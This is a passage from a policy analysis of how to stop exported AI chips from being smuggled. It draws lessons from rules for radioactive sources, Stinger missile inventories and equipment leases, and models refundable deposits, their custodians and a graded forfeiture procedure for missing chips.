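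The holder of a sealed radioactive source must regularly check that it is still there. When the source is no longer needed, the holder has to return it to the supplier, transfer it to another authorised user or send it to a storage or disposal site. Manufacturers engrave an identifying number on the capsule where practical, so a thief can't move the number to a fake by heating off a label.

Many holders of old radioactive sources in the United States kept them because they had no affordable way to dispose of them, and an Energy Department programme has had to collect tens of thousands. A duty to return chips would similarly require someone to accept them. Taking chips back could be a condition of the manufacturer's export licence, since a small data centre in Thailand can't force Nvidia to accept a dead H100.

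The financial security is harder to copy for accelerators. A disused radioactive source is usually a liability, so its holder will gladly give it up if someone else covers the cost, but a retired accelerator can still be worth thousands of dollars. Setting aside only enough money to pay for shredding would ensure that a bankrupt company's chips could be shredded, but it wouldn't discourage a solvent company from selling its chips.

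### Counting Stinger missiles

Like an H100, the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, is small and valuable, has a serial number and would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Their prices are also similar. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) puts a Stinger at $48,882, compared with about $37,500 for an H100 at the 2024 server price.

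The United States began selling Stinger missiles abroad in 1982. Buyers agree in the sales contract to annual inspections, in which US officials are supposed to account for every missile. In 1998 the Pentagon reduced the inspections to 5% of the missiles because buyers were already counting all of them twice a year. It returned to inspecting all of them in 2003.

The following year, congressional auditors found that the Pentagon didn't know how many Stingers it had sold. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004) reported 7,551 exported missiles in Army records but 8,331 in a database at the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA). The Army had no record of any going to Egypt, while DSCA's database listed 89. In one country, officials counted about 30% more missiles than the Army had on file.

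The cause was mostly poor filing. The original shipping lists were on paper, and staff had lost some and probably thrown others away during drives to reduce paperwork. In Japan, American inspectors had only a list from the Japanese government, whose missiles they were supposed to be checking.

GAO also visited three of the US offices that inspect missiles abroad and found that they had different ideas of what an inspection was:

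| Office | Share of missiles inventoried in 2003 | How officials checked them |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 25% | Opened the cases and read the numbers on the missiles |
| Second | About 75% | Read the numbers on the cases and opened about 10% of them |
| Third | 100% | Read the numbers on the cases and opened none |

The office with 100% coverage had the weakest evidence, because it had counted boxes without opening them. A 100% target can encourage this, since opening every box takes longer. For chips, the equivalent would be reading the label on every server without switching any on.

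The Pentagon improved its system by setting up a central database in 2005 and adding other sensitive equipment in 44 countries, according to GAO. Inspectors now use DSCA's *Golden Sentry Enhanced End-Use Monitoring Checklist* to record whether they saw signs of tampering when opening a container and whether they reviewed the buyer's own counts, which two people must make together.

The wars in Ukraine and Gaza have since tested these inventories. In June 2023, inspections were overdue for 60% of the closely monitored weapons in Ukraine, a category that includes Stingers. By May 2024 this had fallen to 12%, even though Ukraine had received many more weapons. The DoD Inspector General attributes the drop to better procedures and a decision to accept inventories by Ukraine's own forces. Such self-reporting is quick, but it provides no independent check on the holder. In Israel, the share of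 such weapons for which the Pentagon had records fell from 69% before the war in Gaza to 44% in November 2024, partly because the Pentagon was short of staff, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025).

Transfers between foreign holders were still a problem after Ukraine's records improved. When another country passed American weapons on to Ukraine, 30% of the items had no inventory data in the Pentagon's database. The two departments involved had never agreed who should notify the American offices at each end of a transfer. A chip registry would have the same gap if it relied on one party to report a resale.

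The holder of a closely monitored weapon also needs written permission from the State Department before disposing of it, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025). Ukraine sends damaged Javelin launch units and some air-to-air missiles to American contractors, who either repair them or destroy their ability to function. A decommissioning rule for chips would require something similar.

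No cash deposit backs these duties, but a government that refuses an inspection risks losing future arms sales and military cooperation, which may matter far more to it than the price of a few missiles. A large cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips also has future purchases to lose, but a shell company that intends to place one order and disappear does not.

There are also many more chips to track. The higher estimate of Stinger exports is 8,331 missiles in 22 years, and the Pentagon still lost count. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported about 16 times as many GPUs in under three years. One advantage of chips is that a working one can identify itself over a network.

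### Leases and loans

A lease gives a private company a reason to want the chip back. In an ordinary equipment lease, the customer pays for a fixed term and can then return the equipment, extend the lease or buy it at market price. The leasing company owns the equipment throughout the lease and bears the risk that it will be worth less than expected.

Other leases are effectively sales on credit. If the customer can't cancel the lease and can buy the equipment for $1 at the end, both parties expect the customer to keep it. American commercial law generally treats such a contract as a loan secured by the equipment, even if it is called a lease. An export rule that favoured leases would therefore have to account for purchase options, or a smuggler could benefit from the rule by labelling a sale as a lease.

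Companies also borrow against chips they own. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing, announced in 2023 that it had borrowed $2.3 billion using its Nvidia chips as collateral. The lender doesn't own the chips but can seize and sell them if the borrower defaults. Lenders often ask for a list of the equipment, limit where the borrower can move it, and reserve the right to inspect it. BIS could use the same information to check a registry.

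A lender mainly wants to be repaid. A borrower who sold the chips to China at a high price could use the proceeds to pay off the loan, and the lender would have no further claim. After a default, the lender might sell the chips to the highest bidder. Leasing companies have a similar incentive when a lease ends. Any duty to return or destroy a chip therefore has to pass to each new owner, including anyone who buys the chip from a lender.

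Owning a chip gives a company rights that an export licence doesn't. Someone who breaks the terms of a licence risks a penalty, but an owner has a claim to the chip itself. The owner can write inspections into the lease and demand the chip back when the term ends, without proving that anyone broke export law. If the customer goes bankrupt, a properly recorded lease should also keep the chip from going to the customer's other creditors.

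The owner may be able to recover a stolen chip from a later buyer, though some legal systems protect people who bought in good faith. But someone has to find the chip, and a local court has to order its return. A Chinese court might be reluctant to send scarce accelerators back to an American leasing company. Lessors had similar trouble recovering aircraft from Russia after 2022. An insured owner might also accept a payout and stop looking, even though the government would still want the chip found.

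### Renting computing power instead

Cloud providers can avoid having to recover chips by keeping them and renting out their computing power over the internet. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) proposed this after President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. The commentary argues that a sold chip goes into a data centre with unknown users, while a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. Each rental renewal is also a chance to negotiate, whereas customers who own chips replace them only every three or four years.

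RAND also expects renting to earn American companies more, because Nvidia would sell the chips to a US cloud provider, which would charge Chinese customers to use them. The provider would have to identify its customers and watch for links to the Chinese military.

Cloud access would be much better than a physical lease for keeping track of hardware, because an American provider would hold the chips and could keep them where US inspectors can visit. But the problem would then be verifying who is using the chips. A front company can open a cloud account just as it can order servers, and cutting off its access doesn't recover a model it has already trained and downloaded.

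Critics of strict controls prefer outright sales. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off supply would push China to develop its own chips faster. The RAND piece argues that renting would also keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. That is plausible for a company that only wants computing power, but less so for a government that wants independence, because a customer who can be disconnected at any moment has a strong reason to look for another supplier.

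Beijing's behaviour since then suggests that whether the US sells or rents out chips may matter less than either side assumed. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales of advanced chips, but Chinese authorities had not let domestic AI companies buy them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Beijing can also make imports conditional on purchases of Chinese chips. It adds that the licence terms for the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, are difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. That difficulty supports RAND's case against selling them.

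US policy has meanwhile moved towards restricting remote access. In May 2026, Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that the House of Representatives had passed a revised Remote Access Security Act, although industry groups and foreign governments objected to such broad power over an international service. Carnegie said it was still unclear how to enforce such controls and when a cloud service should count as an export. The November 2026 rule then restricted some of these rentals, so a programme like RAND's would probably need its own exception or licences.

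### What could work for chips

Chip regulators could copy several features of existing rules. They could accept either a bond or cash, an arrangement importers already know, and protect honest holders by giving refunds when proof arrives late. They could also require a plan for the holder's bankruptcy before the holder gets the chips, as the EU does for radioactive sources. US military services now send more serial numbers to the Pentagon's database before weapons leave for Ukraine, and BIS could likewise require chips' serial numbers before export.

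Temporary imports normally stay in a country for one to three years, while many large operators expect to use their GPUs for five or six. A bond for chips would have to cover them for that long, including through resales, repairs and changes of lender.

Customs bonds also depend on an advantage that an exporting government lacks. When a temporary import overstays, the goods and usually the importer are in the country that requires the goods to leave, and its officers can inspect them. BIS would be trying to recover chips from another country, often from a company with no assets in the United States, so the security would have to be within reach of American authorities before the chips were shipped.

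## How large must a deposit on a chip be, and who should hold it?

No law or published proposal appears to require a refundable deposit on AI accelerators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, relies on licences, due diligence and reports from companies. Avellar and Grunewald designed their mechanisms to detect violations and leave punishment to investigators. The case for a deposit therefore has to draw on the economics of deposits for bottles, batteries and hazardous waste, and any figure for the deposit's size is an estimate.

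Washington attaches other financial conditions to chip sales. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of advanced AI chips that are not meant for the US supply chain, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that licences for the United Arab Emirates required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Neither condition gives a buyer a reason to keep track of a chip, because the cost is the same whether the chip stays in its data centre or disappears. But the Emirati terms suggest that some buyers will accept a financial commitment as large as the purchase.

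### Deposits compared with fines

With a fine, the government has to prove a violation. With a deposit, the holder has to prove compliance.

A deposit is most useful for things that are small and easy to hide. In *Economic Incentives in the Management of Hazardous Wastes*, Russell compared searching for concealed drums of waste to poking bayonets into hay carts to find escaping prisoners. American law already required a tracking form for hazardous waste that left its producer's premises, but federal auditors who studied four states found no case of illegal disposal that had been discovered through reports of missing loads. Russell suggested paying people for proper disposal instead of fining them for improper disposal.

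Paying a reward for every retired chip would be expensive for taxpayers. With a deposit, the buyer funds the reward in advance. *Garbage, Recycling, and Illicit Burning or Dumping* (Fullerton and Kinnaman, 1995) showed why this works for household rubbish. A government can't tax dumping directly because dumping isn't a market transaction. But it can tax everything people buy and refund the tax on whatever they dispose of properly, so only dumped items end up taxed. A government could treat smuggling the same way, by charging a deposit on every exported chip and refunding it for every chip that its holder accounts for.

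Bohm's *Deposit-refund systems* (1981) applied deposits to environmental, conservation and consumer policy. Walls's *Deposit-Refund Systems in Practice and Theory* (2011) lists drinks containers, car batteries, motor oil, tyres and electronics among the products on which governments and businesses now use them. She reports that in theoretical models deposits perform better than taxes on raw materials, disposal fees charged at purchase or subsidies for recycling. In one such comparison, described in Resources for the Future's *Putting a Price on Solid Waste Reduction* and based on 1990 data for five common materials, cutting waste by 10% cost $45 per ton with deposits, $85 with disposal fees and $98 with recycling subsidies.

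Return rates also respond to the size of the deposit. Oregon's rate for drinks containers was about 64% in 2016. The state raised the deposit from 5 to 10 cents in 2017, and by 2018 the rate was above 80%. This is weak evidence for chips, though. An empty bottle is worth almost nothing, so people who don't return one have usually just thrown it away, whereas someone who doesn't return an H100 may have sold it for tens of thousands of dollars.

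The strongest argument for a deposit is that a shell company may be unable to pay a penalty. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that the threat of damages doesn't work against people with few assets because they can't lose more than they have. If a shell company has 1,000 chips and $100,000 in the bank, it can pay at most $100 per chip, whatever penalty the law sets.

Customs investigators have had this problem with companies suspected of evading US trade laws. *4 Ways To Help CBP Curb Shell Co. Import Schemes* describes a group of 23 importers that included apparent shells with shared addresses and registrations filed on the same day. Most either never answered the first request for information or stopped cooperating after it, and such companies can move their business to a new shell before an investigation ends. A deposit avoids the need to pursue a shell company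 for money later, because the company has to pay before it receives a chip.

### The smallest deposit that works

Suppose that a holder can either retire a chip lawfully or sell it to a smuggler and submit false proof that it was destroyed. Five amounts determine which pays better:

- *D* is the deposit.
- *R* is what the holder gets for diverting the chip.
- *L* is what the holder gets for retiring it lawfully, such as a trade-in payment.
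- *f* is the chance that false proof succeeds.
- *F* is the value of any other penalties that the authorities can actually collect if the proof fails.

An honest holder ends up with *L* + *D*. A dishonest one gets *R*, recovers the deposit with probability *f* and pays the other penalties with probability 1 − *f*. Honesty therefore pays at least as well when:

*L* + *D* ≥ *R* + *fD* − (1 − *f*)*F*

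Rearranging this gives the minimum deposit:

*D* ≥ (*R* − *L*) / (1 − *f*) − *F*

A chip might fetch $40,000 from a smuggler and $5,000 as a trade-in. If false proof succeeds one time in five and the authorities can't collect any other penalty, the deposit must be at least $35,000 / 0.8 = $43,750. With that deposit, an honest holder ends up with $48,750, and a dishonest one ends up with the same amount on average. A real deposit should be somewhat higher, so that honesty is clearly more profitable.

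The result depends heavily on the quality of the proof:

| Chance that false proof succeeds | Minimum deposit |
|---|---|
| 0% | $35,000 |
| 20% | $43,750 |
| 50% | $70,000 |
| 80% | $175,000 |
| 90% | $350,000 |

If a photograph and a signed certificate are enough to get a refund, *f* may be close to 1, and no realistic deposit would work. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly passed a company audit, so it isn't safe to assume that *f* is low.

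The deposit could be smaller if a company lost the deposits on all its chips when caught in one false claim. Suppose a false proof succeeds 90% of the time and a company needs one for each of 20 chips. All 20 will succeed only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), which reduces the minimum deposit from $350,000 per chip to about $39,800. This assumes that each proof succeeds or fails independently. If the company has bribed the witness, all 20 will probably succeed together, and the threat of losing every deposit adds little deterrence.

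The lawful value, *L*, matters just as much. If the holder must destroy the chip and gets nothing for it, *L* is zero and the deposit rises to $50,000. If the holder can sell the chip to an approved buyer for $35,000, the gap between the lawful and unlawful prices is only $5,000, and a deposit of $6,250 is enough. Forcing companies to shred chips that still have lawful buyers would therefore make the scheme much more expensive. A better rule would allow registered resale, with a new deposit from the buyer, and require destruction only when a chip has little lawful value left.

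Each dollar of other penalties reduces the required deposit by a dollar, but only if someone can collect it. Criminal penalties require proof of a wilful violation, and BIS reportedly avoids civil penalties when it can't prove knowledge (Grunewald 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*). It is therefore sensible to assume that a foreign shell company will pay no other penalties.

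That assumption is too pessimistic when smugglers have assets in the United States. PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation* reports that the Justice Department seized over $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, about 31% of the scheme's value, in a case against a man named Hsu, his company Hao Global and others. If the authorities could recover the same share whenever proof failed, *F* would be $12,500 in the example and the deposit would fall to $31,250. But prosecutors announce the cases in which they find something to seize, so the average share recovered is surely lower.

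Grunewald proposes rewarding whistleblowers through a programme modelled on one at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. This could also help by reducing *f*, because an employee who knew that a destruction certificate was false would have a reason to report it.

### Using published prices

The $40,000 in the example is a round number, but it can be roughly checked against several sources. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, from a British research institute, describes a case in which three people allegedly ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million, or about $227,000 each. If each server held eight chips, that is $28,300 per chip. The 2024 server price used in earlier calculations implies $37,500 per chip. Aarne and Grunewald give their audit costs both in dollars and as a share of the chips' purchase value, which implies $50,000 per chip.

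The table's other assumptions are the same as in the example: a lawful value of $5,000, a 20% chance that false proof succeeds and no other penalties.

| Basis for the price | Price per chip | Minimum deposit |
|---|---|---|
| BISI's case of 750 servers | $28,300 | $29,200 |
| 2024 server price | $37,500 | $40,600 |
| Aarne and Grunewald's audit estimate | $50,000 | $56,300 |

On these assumptions, the deposit is always slightly more than the price of the chip, so the buyer needs more than twice the chip's price at delivery. These prices are for new hardware bought through normal channels. A new chip probably costs a forbidden buyer more, because the smuggler must cover freight, bribes and the risk of arrest. A chip that has run for four years would usually cost much less.

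### How the deposit changes as the chip ages

A deposit that is right for a new H100 will usually be too large for an old one. Suppose a chip's smuggling value falls by a quarter each year and its lawful value stays at one eighth of its smuggling value, with the other assumptions the same as before.

| Age of chip | Smuggling value | Minimum deposit |
|---|---|---|
| New | $40,000 | $43,750 |
| 1 year | $30,000 | $32,800 |
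| 2 years | $22,500 | $24,600 |
| 3 years | $16,900 | $18,500 |
| 4 years | $12,700 | $13,800 |
| 5 years | $9,500 | $10,400 |

The custodian could return part of the deposit each year. Each payment should depend on a new check that the holder still has the chip, because otherwise a smuggler would get most of the deposit back without proving anything. Yearly payments would also give holders a reason to cooperate with inspectors throughout the chip's life.

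A fixed schedule would be risky, though, because old chips could hold their value if the next generation arrived late or export rules became stricter. A chip that lost only 10% of its value a year would still be worth about $26,200 to a smuggler after four years and would need a deposit of $28,700, more than twice the amount in the table. The custodian should base each year's refund on recent resale prices and keep more of the deposit if those prices stop falling.

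### What it costs an honest holder

Even a full refund leaves the holder worse off if it comes without interest. If a company could otherwise earn 8% a year on its money, a refund of $43,750 in five years is worth only about $29,800 today:

43,750 / 1.08⁵ ≈ 29,800

Over five years, the deposit would cost an honest company about $14,000 per chip, or 35% of what the chip is worth to a smuggler. Aarne and Grunewald expect their audits to cost about $2.50 per chip each year, or $12.50 over the same period. Even if the audits cost ten times that, the deposit would still cost more than 100 times as much as the audits.

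Spending more on proof could therefore reduce holders' total costs. Reducing the chance of successful fraud from 20% to 10% would lower the minimum deposit by about $4,900 and the loss from tying up the money by about $1,550. Holders would save money even if the better proof cost $1,000 per chip.

Some forms of security cost less than a cash deposit that earns no interest. The first five rows of the next table use the same $43,750 and 8%. The 4% interest rate and the surety premiums are assumptions.

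| Arrangement | Cost to an honest holder over five years | What a holder loses if caught diverting the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cash without interest | $14,000 | The deposit |
| Cash without interest, refunded in yearly stages | $8,900 | The part not yet refunded |
| Escrow account paying 4% | $7,500 | The deposit and any interest kept with it |
| Surety bond with a 2% yearly premium | $3,800 | Whatever the surety can recover |
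| Surety bond with a 10% yearly premium | $18,900 | Whatever the surety can recover |
| Trade-in credit | Nothing | The credit |
| Priority for new chips | Nothing | Its place in the queue |

Cash deposits should normally go into an interest-bearing escrow account, where a third-party custodian keeps the money until the agreed conditions are met. Paying interest almost halves the burden on the holder and costs the government nothing if the custodian invests the money safely. Without interest, a refund expected in five years is worth much less today than the amount the holder paid, which weakens the incentive to meet the conditions while the chip is newest and most valuable.

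Surety bonds look cheapest, but unlike cash, they deter the holder only if the surety can recover its payment from the holder or has taken collateral in advance. Otherwise, a shell company could buy a $43,750 bond for $875 a year and then vanish. The surety would pay the government in full, but the government wanted the chip, and the shell company would have lost only the premium.

A careful surety would notice this and either refuse an unknown company or demand collateral for the full amount, which would make the bond as expensive as cash. This scrutiny is useful because the surety has its own money at stake when it judges the buyer. BIS could accept bonds from established companies with assets that a surety can reach, and require cash from everyone else.

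Trade-in credit increases the lawful value of an old chip. If false proof succeeds 20% of the time, every extra dollar of credit reduces the minimum deposit by $1.25. Raising the credit from $5,000 to $10,000 would cut the deposit from $43,750 to $37,500. The manufacturer would have to pay for hardware it may not want, although it could refurbish and resell some of the chips. A shell company has no use for credit, so the lawful value of its chips should be counted as whatever cash it could get for them.

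Priority for new chips costs the manufacturer even less while chips are scarce. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and list a ban on future shipments as a penalty for diversion. A cloud company might hold 1,000 chips and expect to buy another 1,000 in each of the next three years. If each new chip is worth $5,000 more to the company than the best alternative, a ban would cost it $15 million, or $15,000 for each chip it holds now. That would reduce the minimum deposit to $28,750.

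But a ban on buying future chips won't deter a company that is closing down or leaving the AI business. It will also deter customers less if Chinese or other suppliers start to offer chips that are nearly as good. So a ban can reduce a regular customer's deposit but shouldn't replace it.

### Choosing a custodian

The seller is the most convenient custodian, because it already sends the invoice and may take back old chips. But it shouldn't be allowed to keep forfeited deposits. *On the Economics of Bottle Deposits* (2004) shows that the proceeds of deposits tend to lower the price of drinks in a competitive market. The same could happen with chips. If 5% of buyers forfeited $43,750, the seller would gain an average of about $2,200 per chip sold. It could undercut its competitors and would earn the most from customers whose chips went missing. Some resellers are also shell companies that could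 disappear with the deposits.

BIS would have a different conflict of interest. Deposits on a million chips would total $43.75 billion, nearly 100 times the agency's requested budget for 2027. If BIS could keep forfeited money, it would have a strong reason to reject honest claims. Foreign buyers might also worry that a future administration would freeze their refunds during a trade dispute.

A bank in the buyer's own country would reassure the buyer, but American authorities might be unable to collect from it. The buyer's government could also pressure the bank to release the money.

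A better arrangement would be an escrow account at a large American bank, kept separate from the bank's and the seller's own assets. The contract should specify what proof the bank needs, who judges a disputed claim and how soon the bank must pay. The holder should receive the interest, and forfeited money should go to the US Treasury's general fund so that neither BIS nor the seller gains from a missing chip.

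Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss escrow as a way for the United States to reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that the countries would have to agree on who controls the money and when to return it. Those questions are easier for chips, since each deposit is tied to one chip's serial number and the refund depends on a physical event. But a foreign buyer would still have to trust an American institution to decide whether that event had happened.

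The scheme also has to specify who gets the refund. Walls notes that in many schemes the refund goes to the businesses that collect or process used products instead of the consumers who bought them. This may reduce administrative costs and produce better environmental results. For AI chips, this arrangement would be dangerous, because a destruction firm could earn $43,750 by falsely certifying that it had destroyed a chip and then sell the chip. The firm should get a fixed fee, and the refund should go to the chip's holder.

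When a holder resells a chip, the new owner should pay its deposit before the custodian refunds the old one. Otherwise nobody would have money at stake between the refund and the new payment, and a smuggler would move the chip then.

### Can a rich buyer simply pay?

A deposit might lead a wealthy buyer to think it had bought permission to divert the chip. The best-known evidence for this effect comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents almost doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to arrive on time before the fine, but then came to see lateness as a service they could pay for.

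The fine was only 10 shekels, about $3 at the time. A deposit larger than the price of the chip should create a much stronger financial incentive, and professional smugglers probably feel little obligation that a deposit could weaken. The experiment is more relevant to ordinary companies. A manager who has lost track of 20 chips might decide that forfeiting the deposits is enough and stop looking for the chips. This is another reason forfeiture must not end the duty to account for a chip.

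Buyers' wealth is a more serious problem than attitude, because the formula treats *R* as a fixed price, but a smuggler can charge more if a buyer in China is willing to cover the forfeited deposit. *R* should be the most that such a buyer would pay. If that is $100,000, the minimum deposit rises to $118,750, more than three times the 2024 price of an H100. In the Hao Global case, the defendants allegedly received $50 million in wire transfers from China to fund the scheme, which suggests that some buyers can pay large sums in advance.

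Even if smugglers treat a deposit as just another expense, it means they get fewer chips for the same money. With a deposit of $43,750 and a 20% chance of getting it back through fraud, a smuggler loses $35,000 per chip on average. This would raise the buyer's cost per chip from $40,000 to $75,000, so the same budget would buy 47% fewer chips. On the 140,000 smuggled chips in CNAS's median estimate for 2024, forfeited deposits would total $4.9 billion.

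Having to pay deposits in advance would also hinder front companies. At the 2024 price, the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro indictment would contain nearly 67,000 chips and require deposits of about $2.9 billion. A front company would have to explain to an American bank where that money came from, and the bank might discover the buyer behind the company.

None of this would stop a government that wanted the chips at any price. Patell and Guest explain that a financial penalty makes a promise credible only if it exceeds what even the most aggressive party would gain by breaking the promise. Otherwise that party can pretend to cooperate until breaking the promise becomes worthwhile. They also note that sums that look large today could seem trivial if powerful AI produced enormous economic growth. A government that expected such growth might consider $4.9 billion a reasonable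 price for computing power.

The same amount would probably deter many commercial smugglers, who need to make a profit on each chip. Licensing officials therefore shouldn't approve a suspicious buyer merely because it offers a large deposit. The offer may even be a warning sign, since an honest company would normally object to tying up so much money.

### The burden on small buyers

Honest small buyers would find a deposit harder to pay than rich smugglers would. A university that bought eight servers at the 2024 price would pay $2.4 million for them and another $2.8 million in deposits on their 64 chips. It would eventually get the deposits back, but it might not be able to raise the money.

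The cost of tying up the money also depends on the company's borrowing rate. If the deposit earned no interest, a large cloud provider that borrows at 5% would lose about $9,500 per chip over five years, while a start-up that borrows at 15% would lose about $22,000. The scheme would therefore favour the largest companies, even if all buyers faced the same rules.

Exempting small orders from deposits would create a loophole. Under the licensing plan that Tom's Hardware describes, shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would get faster approval. If those shipments also needed no deposit, a smuggler could buy 10,000 chips without paying one by splitting the order among ten shell companies.

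Small buyers could instead rent computing power from a cloud provider that has paid the deposit, or lease servers from a company with a large continuing bond. A group of universities could share a bond, which would give them a reason to watch one another's hardware. Each option puts a larger organisation between BIS and the small user, and that organisation would have to be responsible for the chips.

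A guaranteed lawful buyer would help most. If Nvidia promised to buy back a university's chips for $35,000 each when smugglers were paying $40,000, the minimum deposit would fall to $6,250 per chip, or $400,000 for all 64. Nvidia could lower its offer each year as the chips aged. The guarantee would cost Nvidia little if it could resell the chips to approved customers at a similar price. But the deposit can stay this low only while smugglers pay little more than lawful buyers, and stricter export controls tend to widen that price gap.

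## What happens when a chip is not returned?

Any deposit scheme needs a rule for when the holder forfeits the deposit. From outside, a chip sold to a smuggler looks the same as one left in the wrong warehouse. Taking the deposit the day after a missed deadline would punish honest companies for a courier's mistake, but refunding it for any plausible excuse would let smugglers keep both the chip and the money.

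No US rule sorts missing chips by cause. The last column lists suggested treatments of the deposit, based on its purpose.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late return | Courier records, or the chip still answers from its declared site | Repeated requests for more time | Stays in escrow |
| Honest loss, such as breakage | The dead module, error logs and a warranty claim | More failures than a fleet of that size should have | Refunded once the holder hands over the module |
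| Theft | A police report and insurance claim from before any audit | The holder reported it only after a notice | Forfeited, but refunded if the chip is recovered |
| Insolvency | A court filing and the administrator's inventory | Chips left shortly before the filing | Stays in escrow while the administrator takes over the duty |
| Seizure by a state | An official order, and the holder no longer has the chips | The holder still uses them | Forfeited if the holder still benefits |
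| Deliberate diversion | The chip answers from a forbidden place, or its papers are false | An innocent buyer may have received it from someone else | Forfeited, with penalties |

Theft is the hardest of these to tell apart from diversion, because a smuggler can report a sale as a burglary. A company that reported a burglary to the police and its insurer before anyone asked about the chips has better evidence than one that discovered the burglary after receiving a notice.

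There is a good case for taking the deposit even when a chip really was stolen, because the chip is still in unknown hands. The holder was in the best position to guard the chip and could have insured the deposit. If theft were an excuse, a convincing fake burglary would be worth $43,750 per chip at the deposit calculated earlier. A holder that can't account for a chip should therefore lose the deposit, but it should be punished only if it was at fault, so a company that was robbed shouldn't also pay a fine.

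When a chip owner becomes insolvent, the chips usually still exist, but a court-appointed administrator controls them and has to raise money for the creditors. The highest bidder may be a smuggler, so the administrator must take over the owner's duty to account for the chips. Inspectors should also compare the administrator's inventory with the chip registry, since owners who expect to go bankrupt may sell chips beforehand.

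### A graded response

Officials should start with steps they can reverse. Blocking a deposit refund for a month does little harm to an honest company, but publicly accusing it of smuggling could ruin it.

| Step | Who acts | Status for AI chips in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and time to explain | BIS | BIS can review export records now; a deadline for producing a chip is a proposal |
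| Inspection | BIS or an export auditor | BIS inspections exist; accredited export auditors are a proposal |
| Forfeiture | The custodian, after an independent decision | Not in force; inferred from customs bonds |
| Suspension of supply | BIS or the manufacturer | BIS can refuse licences and restrict named companies; automatic suspension for a missing chip is a proposal |
| Civil penalty | BIS | In force, but BIS needs a violation |
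| Criminal penalty | The Justice Department and a court | In force, but prosecutors must prove a crime |
| Repossession | The chip's owner or a lender | Possible under a lease or loan, if local courts cooperate |
| Remote disabling | A regulator that issues operating licences | A proposal |

A notice gives an honest company time to find its records, but it also gives a smuggler time to borrow chips or forge papers. If the first evidence suggests diversion, inspectors should arrive before the company receives notice. If a chip requested at random arrives late or shows signs of tampering, Avellar and Grunewald would treat it like a missing chip, as grounds for an investigation or an on-site audit.

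A holder could lose a deposit without any proof that it broke export law, so the procedure has to be fair. The notice should list the serial numbers and the kinds of proof the holder can offer. Someone who gains nothing from the forfeiture should make the decision, and the holder should be able to appeal before the custodian pays the money to the Treasury.

Forfeiture of the deposit doesn't give the government the chip. Normally, only an owner or a secured lender can repossess equipment, and a buyer who paid in full owns what it bought. A sales contract could let the manufacturer buy back any chip whose holder violates the duty to return it, but this right would be as hard to enforce abroad as a lease. If smuggled chips are within reach, US prosecutors can also ask a court to let them seize the chips, as they did in the Hao Global case.

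### An order with 40 missing chips

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys 1,000 H100s in 125 servers and pays a deposit of $43,750 per chip, or $43.75 million in total. Three months later an auditor arrives unannounced and asks to test 59 randomly chosen chips. With 4% of the fleet missing, the sample has a 91% chance of including at least one missing chip. It includes two, so the auditor counts the whole fleet and finds that five servers, containing 40 chips, are missing.

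Breakdowns can't explain this, because at the replacement rate of the supercomputer Delta, a fleet of 1,000 chips should have about one failure in three months.

| Day | What happens | Chips unaccounted for | Their deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BIS sends a notice listing 40 serial numbers, and the custodian blocks refunds on them | 40 | $1,750,000 |
| 14 | The company replies that 8 chips are being repaired, thieves took 16 and it can't find the other 16 | 40 | $1,750,000 |
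| 30 | The server builder produces the 8 chips, and an inspector tests them | 32 | $1,400,000 |
| 45 | Inspectors find that the company reported the theft to the police and its insurer before the audit | 32 | $1,400,000 |
| 60 | An independent arbiter declares 32 deposits forfeit, and BIS pauses the company's next licence | 32 | $1,400,000 |
| 75 | The company appeals, and the money stays in escrow | 32 | $1,400,000 |

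The company argues on appeal that it shouldn't pay for a crime against it. The arbiter upholds the forfeiture because the contract has no exception for theft, but finds that the company wasn't at fault for the 16 stolen chips. BIS therefore keeps the licence on hold only because of the other 16, which the company can't explain. Investigators look for payments, shipping records and employees who know what happened, and a whistleblower reward could help them.

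A year after the notice, the police recover the stolen chips. An inspector tests them, and the company gets back the full $700,000 with interest. The custodian can pay this promptly if the contract requires it to hold forfeited money for a fixed period, perhaps two years, before sending it to the Treasury.

The company then finds the other 16 chips in a second warehouse. A full refund would be risky, because a holder could rent chips to a forbidden user for a year, bring them back and lose none of its deposit. The contract could instead deduct what the chips might have earned from the refund. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, a chip could earn $17,520 in a year, so the refund would be $26,230 per chip, or about $420,000 for all 16. If reliable records showed that the chips had been switched off the whole time, the company could get the rest of the deposit.

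If those chips had instead responded from China to a landmark server, the company would get no refund, and BIS and the Justice Department would have evidence of a violation. If the company had also forged its police report, it could forfeit all 1,000 deposits under the contract. Losing $43.75 million would be out of proportion for two mislaid servers, but it would strongly deter companies from forging proof.

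### The aircraft that stayed in Russia

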